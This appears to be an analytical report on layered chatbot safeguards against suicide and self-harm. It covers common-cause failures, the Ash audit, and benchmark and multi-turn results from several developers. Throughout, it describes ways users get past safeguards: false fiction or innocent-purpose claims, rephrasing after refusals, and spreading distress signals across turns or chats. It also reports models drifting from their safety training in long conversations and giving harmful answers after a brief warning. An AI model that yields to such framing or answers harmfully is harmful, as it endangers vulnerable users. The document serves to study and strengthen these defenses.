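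Refusals need careful wording, however. Paracetamol packs carry a warning about overdose, and 29 of the 60 patients had noticed it. It made no difference to 23 of them, and six said it had strengthened their decision, in some cases because it confirmed that an overdose would work. A chatbot could have the same effect if it justifies a refusal by explaining how dangerous something is.

Unlike a fence, a chatbot can keep talking. If the conversation continues for an hour after the refusal, the delay is an hour, however quickly the user could have rephrased the question. Continued conversation is also closer to what happened to the people in Seiden's study. The idea is promising but largely untested. Too and colleagues found only one study of encouraging people to seek help without other measures, and none of intervention by other people alone. Signs with crisis information stood on the Golden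 Gate Bridge for many years while about 30 people a year died there. Nobody knows how many would have died without the signs, but they were less effective than the net. A refusal followed only by a helpline number may be closer to the signs, and chatbots that stop asking about safety once the user changes the subject lose much of the delay they could have created.

Displacement is the most serious risk in applying means restriction to chatbots. A user who is refused might go to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to a forum where people encourage suicide. Either could be worse than the original conversation, just as heroin was worse for people who switched to it from OxyContin. This risk is a reason to withhold the dangerous detail but continue the conversation and leave the account open. It is a poor reason to supply the detail, because the user could then have both the information and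 the chatbot.

Companies could already measure how often users rephrase a question after a refusal, change the subject, or leave, but they can't see where the users who leave go next. Researchers could test whether barriers on bridges shifted suicides elsewhere because coroners and other officials record suicides wherever they occur. There is no comparable record of users moving from one chatbot to another.

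## When several layers fail together

A refusal may delay a user only briefly, but other safeguards can still catch what it misses. How much protection they add depends on whether they tend to fail on the same occasions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of defense in depth, which includes "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense." A company can make its safeguards redundant by adding more of them, but making them independent is harder, and a company may not know when they aren't.

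### Three layers that each miss one request in ten

Suppose a chatbot has three layers and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. A request gets through only if all three miss it. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, calls two failures independent when knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If the three layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of dangerous requests get through.

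A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that makes several layers fail together. Engineers often allow for it with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause common to all of them. If p is the chance that any one layer fails, then

chance that all three fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here βp is the chance that a shared cause makes all three layers fail, and ((1 − β)p)³ is the chance that they all fail for separate reasons. If a fifth of each layer's failures share one cause, the total is 0.02 + 0.0005, or about 2%. That lets through about twenty times as many dangerous requests as before, yet each layer still misses only 10% when someone tests it alone.

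The same formula gives the effect of several possible improvements:

| Design | Dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.10% |
| Three layers with β = 0.2 | 2.05% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared weakness | 2.00% |
| Three layers with β = 0.2 that each miss 5% instead of 10% | 1.01% |
| Two layers with β = 0.2, plus an independent one that misses 30% | 0.79% |
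| Three layers with β = 0.05 | 0.59% |

A fourth layer adds almost no protection if it shares the others' weakness. A layer that misses 30% of requests does more good than one that misses 10% with the same weakness as the others, as long as its own failures are unrelated to theirs. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. They would therefore often put research effort into a less reliable technique that fails in different cases from the rest.

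### A hundred attempts

A small gap matters more when people keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, that chance is about 10% for the independent layers and 87% for the layers with β = 0.2.

However, one person's attempts are not independent. Someone who asks the same question in slightly different words may run into the same strength or weakness every time. In the extreme case, 2% of users would succeed on every attempt and 98% would never succeed, so 100 attempts would be no more dangerous than one. But users can also learn from their attempts, by changing whatever seems to have caused a refusal and reusing what worked. Their chances then improve as they go, and the 87% calculated for independent attempts could be too low.

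Some people also stop after one refusal, so the 10% and 87% figures don't predict what will happen to any particular person. They are still useful for comparing two designs.

### Reason's Swiss cheese

The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can be active failures, such as a worker's mistake, or latent failures, such as a flawed design or a bad management decision, which can go unnoticed for years. A latent failure is especially dangerous when it creates the same weakness in several layers.

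*Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals label X-rays, have the surgeon mark the site when first meeting the patient, and check the records again in the operating room. In an emergency, all three checks can fail. A hurried technologist may mislabel the film, and the patient may already be unconscious when the surgeon first meets them. All three checks need time, so they are less separate than they look. AHRQ considers this kind of combined failure distressingly common in health care.

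Reason's Swiss cheese model fits deliberate evasion less well. Its holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the picture draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action." Someone who wants to defeat a safeguard looks for the holes. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes a similar distinction for nuclear plants. Security staff face intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers didn't, while safety engineers mostly deal with natural hazards and human error. A vulnerable user who changes a question after each refusal is also looking for a hole, even if clumsily.

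Critics have also called Reason's model simplistic and too general. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) answers them and concludes that the model is still relevant, partly because high-risk industries still use it. The model is a good reminder that no barrier is perfect, and it misleads designers only if they count the barriers without checking where each one is weak.

### When redundancy causes the accident

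The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Reason's critics. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the theory he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems where nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact and where trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. He also thought backup devices made matters worse by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

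Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her coauthors find his case against redundancy compelling, but they think his conclusion is too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered.

Redundancy works against random failures but does little against a mistake that affects every copy. In May 1983, a Lockheed L-1011 with 172 people aboard lost all three engines near Miami because mechanics had left the seals off a newly installed oil plug in each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the seal that failed in 1986, but the first seal's failure led to the second's. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

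Some accidents happen even though no part fails. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal that it had landed. The software shut down the engines, as it was designed to do after landing, and the spacecraft crashed.

A chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose a company trains its model to help novelists, and sets its classifier to ignore fiction so that novelists don't see needless warnings. The company's reviewers read only what the classifier flags. A person in crisis who claims to be writing a novel may then get a dangerous answer that no reviewer sees, even though every layer worked as designed.

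Leveson and her coauthors would rather remove a hazard or simplify a system than add another barrier. For a chatbot, this is another reason to withhold the most dangerous details from everyone. They also point out that designers can put lifeboats on a ship without knowing every way it might sink. An alert to a friend has some of the same advantage, because the friend can help regardless of what went wrong in the conversation.

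### Guards who rely on one another

After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers, and one insider could defeat the whole force. People also take less care when they think somebody else will do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. Finally, an organization that feels safer may take more risks, which is called risk compensation.

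Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives a possible example of shirking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that each reviewer was less thorough because there were so many. But they could also have missed the error for a shared reason, such as checking the spacecraft against the same faulty drawing.

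Bunn accepts that guards affect one another's performance, but objects that there was no public data on how strong the effect is. In his version of Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tries milder assumptions, in which each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they otherwise succeed or fail independently.

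| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Security collapses under Sagan's assumption, but it improves a lot under the mildest one. Bunn adds that larger forces have advantages too. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a site with enough staff can require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that an insider never does them alone.

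Later theoretical work has not settled how strong the effect is. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a formal model in which adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because each member makes less effort. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a growing guard force. Adding guards backfired because some could be insiders, and shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. These results show that Sagan's worry is coherent, but they depend on assumptions about how people behave.

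Shirking is a plausible problem for the human layers of a chatbot's safeguards. A reviewer may read less carefully after seeing that the user has already received a crisis banner. A friend who gets an alert may assume that the family has heard too. Bunn recommended measuring such effects in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage. Similarly, a company could slip test conversations into its reviewers' queue and see whether the reviewers catch fewer of them when they know that other people will also check.

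### One false story, several layers

Rausand divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why something failed, and the coupling factor explains why several things failed at once. For example, two pressure sensors may both give wrong readings because solids have clogged the pipe connection they share.

In a chatbot, the root cause might be a person in crisis who claims to be writing a novel. The coupling factor is that the model and the classifier both give weight to this claim. If it leads one to treat a request as harmless, it may well lead the other to do the same. A company can't stop users from lying, but it can change how many layers a lie affects.

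Rausand looks for coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. Chatbot layers can share all of these. A company may build its classifier from the same model that writes the answers, and one team may write the policy for both. If that policy treats fiction as low risk, both layers will have the same gap.

Buying a classifier from another company may help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge is biased toward models that resemble it. Neither finding concerns self-harm, but both are good reasons to test two models together before treating them as separate layers.

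Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven ways they could fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to ordinary training, including learning from human ratings and from AI ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison rests on reasoning instead of experiments and concerns catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Still, it gives a company little reason to count several rounds of similar training as separate layers.

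Layers can also depend on each other directly. Zio (2025) describes systems whose chance of failure depends on whether an earlier system worked. Human reviewers who read only flagged conversations are an example, because they never see what the classifier misses. If the same flag also triggers the alert to a parent or friend, the classifier, the reviewer and the contact all fail together whenever the classifier misses a conversation.

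### Ash: two systems reading the same messages

The best available evidence on how two such layers perform together comes from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash's model on four published benchmarks and then audited 20,000 real conversations.

Ash has two systems for handling suicide and self-harm. The first is the conversational model, which was trained on de-identified psychotherapy records and expert-labeled examples. It is supposed to offer crisis resources when it detects enough risk. The second is a separate classifier, in which a fast model picks out user messages that might be relevant and a slower language model checks them. If the slower model confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's answers more closely for up to five turns.

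The classifier has no access to the conversational model's answers or internal state, so the model's errors can't spread to the classifier. But the two systems aren't fully independent, because both rely on what the user writes.

For the benchmarks, the researchers ran Ash's conversational model alone, without the classifier or the banner, and compared it with six general-purpose models. One benchmark has ten prompts each on self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. The researchers gave each model every prompt 100 times. After each answer, they sent a short message claiming an innocent purpose and recorded the next reply. Another AI model judged which replies were harmful.

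| Model | Harmful replies on self-harm, no purpose given | Harmful replies on self-harm, innocent purpose given | All three topics, no purpose given | All three topics, innocent purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 17.2% | 50.9% |
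| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | 25.1% | 75.7% |

Ash had the lowest overall rate of harmful replies both times. But on self-harm, the claim of an innocent purpose raised its rate from 4 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, and its lead over Gemini 3 Flash was no longer statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful replies after the claim, as did Ash on substance use.

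The 100 harmful replies could have come from one prompt that failed every time, or from ten prompts that each failed a tenth of the time. The average failure rate is the same, but in the first case a user who sends the failing prompt gets a harmful answer on every attempt, while in the second a user might need several attempts to get one. This is another reason not to treat repeated attempts as independent.

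All the models scored close to 100% on two other benchmarks, one made up of plainly unsafe requests and the other of longer attempts to change the apparent purpose of a conversation. The longer attempts covered only two scenarios, and a model can evidently resist those but still give way to a simpler claim elsewhere.

The remaining benchmark measured how often the models directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Ash did so 11% of the time, and the others between 19% and 68%. Stamatis and colleagues caution that a lower rate isn't necessarily safer. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with at least 74% for the others.

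### What the classifier missed

The audit covered the whole Ash system in ordinary use. The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged any that showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's own classifier had missed.

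| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Crisis resources given by the conversational model | 42 | 35 | 77 |

For September, the researchers sent a conversation to clinicians if it was flagged in at least one of four readings. This produced more reviews than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December the researchers required at least three flags.

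The classifier missed 80 conversations with confirmed risk, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user said afterward that the urge had gone, so a missing helpline doesn't always mean a conversation went badly.

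One case shows how a layer can catch what another misses. A user had explained a private code for self-harm and levels of danger, then later used only the code. The classifier didn't respond because the coded messages contained nothing explicit, but the conversational model recognized the code and gave crisis resources.

If all 456 conversations that the classifier caught involved real risk, it caught about 85% of the 536 at-risk conversations. Tests on artificial messages might lead developers to expect better. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a crisis filter from the health company Verily caught 99% of crises in simulated single messages, compared with 42% and 76% for two general-purpose filters. About 91% of those crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, whereas real users often say less and spread it over several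 messages. The figures are not directly comparable, because Verily's filter is a different product and most of the researchers work for the company.

### How far the Ash results go

The three failures were 0.38% of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations, without seeing the judge's or classifier's results, to look for failures the judge had missed. Six of these conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the model had given crisis resources in all of them.

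When researchers find no failures in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n. For the 600 conversations, this gives an upper bound of 0.50%. Clinicians also found no failures in the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, which gives a bound of 0.94%.

The 0.50% bound is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all conversations, and only six of them involved danger. Zero failures in those six is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39% among such conversations. The larger audit is more informative. Allowing for cases the judge may have missed, Stamatis and colleagues estimate between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations.

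The audit also doesn't quite measure whether the model and the classifier fail independently. The model failed in 3 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, or about 4%. If it also fails in about 4% of the conversations that the classifier catches, the failures are independent. If it fails in only 1% of those, the two tend to fail on the same conversations. Stamatis and colleagues do not report that rate. Even if they did, the comparison would be imprecise, because with only three failures the 95% interval around the 4% runs from about 1% to 11%.

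Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded a fifth. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing failures and using blind review, but an outside group should repeat the audit. That group should also examine more than crisis resources, because a user can receive a helpline number and a harmful answer in the same conversation.

Most importantly, ordinary use does not test determined evasion. People who choose a mental health app and share their data for research have little reason to hide their distress from it. The audit mostly tested whether Ash understood people who were indirect or ambiguous. The benchmark did test false claims about purpose, but without the classifier, so we don't know how often such a claim defeats both systems.

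Nuclear regulators specify the number and abilities of the attackers that a plant must withstand. Bunn notes that guards who can easily stop three attackers may be far too few for ten. A chatbot's maker could likewise specify whether its layers should protect only a person who asks openly, or also one who invents a reason and returns with it every night for a month.

### Making layers more independent

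Zio's list of defenses against shared failures includes equipment from different manufacturers and equipment that works on different physical principles. A second classifier from another company is like a sensor from another manufacturer. It may have different faults, but it still reads the same message. A layer must use different information to work on a different principle.

One option is to check the chatbot's answer without looking at the user's explanation, so that a false story can't affect the result. This check could still miss information that the chatbot gives out in small, harmless-looking pieces.

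Layers can also work on different time scales. A system that carries signs of risk from one conversation to the next, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, may still have a record of distress from the week before. To mislead it, a person would have to plan ahead or keep up the false story for much longer, which is difficult in a crisis that began an hour ago.

Other people have information that the user never typed. A friend may know that there is no novel, or that the person has stopped answering calls. A company could let any of several signals trigger an alert instead of relying on one classifier. Reviewers could also read a small random sample of unflagged conversations, as the clinicians did with Ash, though this reduces users' privacy somewhat.

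A company can also measure how independent its layers are by testing them on conversations it knows to be dangerous and recording which layers miss each one. If one layer misses 15% of the conversations, another misses 4%, and their failures are independent, both will miss about 0.6%. A much higher figure would point to a shared weakness. The test set should include people playing users who lie about their purpose, because a lie can defeat both layers at once even if their failures are independent when users are candid.

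## How conversational safeguards weaken over time and across chats

A chatbot can handle one message well and still fail the same person an hour later, or in a new chat the next day. Most of these failures are of five kinds. A user can exploit any of them on purpose, but all five also happen to people who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

| Failure | What the system sees | What it lacks | How it happens without intent |
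|---|---|---|---|
| Risk expressed indirectly | A question that looks factual or ordinary | The reason for asking | The user is ashamed, or asks as they would ask a search engine |
| A changed account of purpose | A new explanation for a request | Any way to check it | The user adds true context |
| Decline in a long conversation | Everything said so far | Behavior that stays as its maker trained it | The user keeps talking |
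| Signals split between chats | The current chat | Signs of distress in earlier ones | The user opens a new chat for a new subject |
| Underrated severity | The dangerous content itself | An accurate estimate of how serious it is | The user states the problem openly |

### Indirect questions

*Between Help and Harm* gives detailed figures on how models respond to single messages. The researchers gathered about 239,000 messages from 12 public collections of mental health conversations and randomly selected 2,046 for the main test. GPT-4o mini, which had agreed with human experts more closely than two other models did, classified each message as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. Five models then answered each message three times, without seeing anything else from the user. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists had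 helped to write.

| Model | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, suicidal thoughts | Harmful answers, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The overall rates are low partly because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The grades are also approximate. GPT-4o mini came within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, while the two humans came within one point of each other 95% of the time.

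These figures don't separate direct messages from indirect ones, and the researchers use examples to argue that indirect questions are a weak point. In one, a user mentioned having written a farewell letter, and GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job. Models also gave neutral answers to messages they could label as signs of a crisis, so better detection alone would not solve the problem. Grok 4 Fast often opened with a brief warning and then answered in full, and a company that only checked replies for a warning would count those as successes.

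*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones.

### When the stated purpose changes

A user may say they feel hopeless, ask for something the chatbot withholds, and then give a harmless reason for wanting it. The reason may be true, since people who study or write about suicide can feel hopeless too. The two statements suggest different levels of risk, and the chatbot can't verify either. Even a short claim can have a large effect, as it did on Ash's answers about self-harm in benchmark tests by Stamatis and colleagues.

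A sensible rule is for the chatbot to consider a user's later explanation without disregarding what they said earlier. OpenAI described a similar approach in May 2026, when it said it had trained ChatGPT to interpret ambiguous requests in light of earlier signs of distress. Under this rule, an honest user who mentioned a bad week may get a more guarded answer to a question about their coursework. That seems acceptable if the chatbot withholds only details the coursework doesn't require.

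### Long conversations

OpenAI wrote in its August 26, 2025 statement that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. As an example, it said ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

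A model's training doesn't change during a chat, but the model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, which keeps growing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews research on persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the personality its developer gave it. One group measured significant drift within eight rounds when copies of a model talked to each other. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving as an assistant, and saw models drift along it in long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

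A model's earlier replies also influence its later ones. Anthropic tested this by having newer Claude models take over partway through real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles, which earlier Claude models had sometimes handled badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so it has to change course to respond well. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Developers can evidently improve a model's ability to recover from bad earlier replies.

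Longer conversations seem to weaken safeguards even when the model has made no earlier mistake. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment that inserted statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, after up to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably when they appeared later in the conversation.

### Small signs in an ordinary conversation

A long conversation can also make risk harder to notice by scattering the signs across many messages. Someone who asks for help with a recipe, a message to a friend and a work problem may mention in passing that they aren't sleeping, aren't eating and have stopped seeing people. Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots connected such remarks.

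The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London, who helped write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Every scenario used the same everyday conversation and contained five worrying remarks. None of these stated a crisis, but together they called for a response. In one version, the user made all five remarks in the 21st message. In the other, the user made one remark every five messages, ending with the 21st. An AI judge rated the chatbot's reply to the 21st message on a five-step scale, from no acknowledgment of distress to putting the user's safety ahead of the task. Two of the support workers had set the minimum acceptable step for each scenario.

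| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested some support, remarks together | Suggested some support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

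When the remarks were further apart, only one of the support workers changed their expectations, and only in one scenario. Four of the six models, however, responded much more weakly.

The 3% figure makes GPT-5.5 look worse than it was, since the model still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. The researchers also graded only the last reply, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor five messages earlier. The judge may have been biased, since it was a Claude model and the two Claude models did best. But one researcher graded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely with the judge, and favoritism would have to be enormous to explain a gap between 87% and 3%.

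Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' guidelines may explain part of the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and volunteer information they would want. OpenAI tells its models never to override the user's request, which could lead them to finish the recipe and address nothing else. The experiment can't show whether the guidelines are the cause. It also measured offers of support, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that overlooks scattered remarks would supply dangerous information.

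An earlier experiment on suicide risk, which they also describe, had a similar result. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when one prompt contained all of a user's messages, and in 50% when the same messages arrived over five turns. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, which may explain some of the difference.

### Separate chats

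Starting a new chat removes the bad replies that might make a model's later replies worse, but it can also remove every sign that the user is in danger. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

People make the same mistake when they judge each incident alone. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of them, practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if someone had considered the earlier assessments together. A chatbot's maker is better placed than those agencies because it may hold all the chats under one account. But it has to decide how much of a person's history to carry forward, and for how long.

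### Underrated severity

A classifier typically scores each message or answer and blocks those above a threshold. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was adjusting its thresholds to catch more of the content its classifiers had scored too low. A lower threshold catches content that scored just under the old one, but catching harmful content that scored far below it requires a better classifier.

Professionals also underrate danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Experts don't fully agree on what a good response looks like either. Clinicians who rated the answers of OpenAI's models for the company agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so developers have no exact standard for training a classifier. OpenAI's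 *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a related reason for human review: automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent. Reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and look for a pattern over time.

### Routing and the October 2025 update

OpenAI's first remedy was to change which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the August statement, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist manipulation. By late October, it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

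Routing is passive protection, but the system has to detect signs of distress before it can switch models. If the router and the classifier rely on the same signals, a conversation that doesn't show those signals will stay with the weaker model and go unflagged.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses in several areas of mental health. The reductions ranged from 65% for suicide and self-harm to 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI counted a response as unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with the company's own guidelines, so the figures include replies that were only incomplete.

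Other measurements support a large improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of compliant responses rose from 77% to 91%, which cuts failures by about 61%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's system card addendum, the score on a separate test of self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it chose because they were likely to cause failures.

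The 65% estimate has the advantage of coming from real use, but OpenAI can count failures only in conversations it identifies as sensitive. If a person hides their distress well enough to escape detection, a bad answer to that person doesn't appear in the figures.

### How safety summaries work

The main remedy for signals split between chats came in May 2026. OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier conversations that might matter in a rare, serious case. They work roughly as follows:

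1. A user says something in one chat that may bear on a serious risk. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when this justifies a note and how much earlier context is relevant.
2. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the note. It should contain only facts relevant to safety, and OpenAI does not use it for personalization or as a general memory.
3. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, which it hasn't specified.
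4. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later chat, ChatGPT takes it into account.
5. ChatGPT can then try to calm the situation, withhold details, or steer the user toward something safer.

The difficult step is deciding when a summary is relevant. Summaries are most useful when the later message looks ordinary, but an ordinary message also gives the least reason to check for one. OpenAI hasn't explained how it handles this.

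In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone in chat after chat, and that person might never learn why. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

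In suicide and self-harm tests, OpenAI reported improvements of 50% within long conversations and 39% across separate ones. The 39% figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In tests involving threats to other people, the improvements were 16% within long conversations and 52% across separate ones. OpenAI gave no baselines, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving four cases in ten unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten unsafe.

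If the figures are relative improvements, ChatGPT had previously responded safely in at most 67% of the long-conversation tests and 72% of the tests spanning several conversations, because higher rates would have risen past 100%. The tests were deliberately hard, and ChatGPT would have done better in ordinary conversations. But at least some of the failures came after the October update and its reported 95% reliability, which suggests that a result on one set of long conversations may not carry over to another.

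OpenAI has continued to combine signals from several conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares results with and without this safeguard on self-harm tests in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reports significant gains with the safeguard on all the tests.

### Multi-turn results from developers

In developers' newer tests, the conversation depends on the model's replies. Until early 2026, OpenAI mostly tested models on fixed transcripts, which the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced simulated users who respond to what the model says.

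OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies on self-harm that complied with policy for four successive models: 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 97.6% for GPT-5.2, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 and 91.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers the last two largely comparable, but both scored lower than GPT-5.2, so newer models are not always safer.

These percentages count individual replies, but a user experiences a whole conversation. Suppose every conversation has 20 replies, and 8.7% of all replies break the rules. If the bad replies are scattered at random, about 84% of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.913²⁰). If they fill entire conversations, only about 9% do. The published score is the same either way. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by scoring whole conversations. A chatbot passes a conversation if it responds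 adequately to at least 60% of the turns that show risk, but it can't get full marks if it misses a turn that discloses suicidal planning or action.

Some harm doesn't appear in any single reply. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) discusses users who gradually come to depend on a chatbot through its long-term empathy and comfort. A judge who reads one reply at a time could approve every message in these conversations.

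Anthropic's results show that single-message scores can be a poor predictor of how a model handles longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and 86%. Part of the gap between the two tests reflects the multi-turn test's higher standard, which includes asking clarifying questions and offering resources without overwhelming the user. Still, the two models were less than two points apart on single messages and 30 points apart in conversation.

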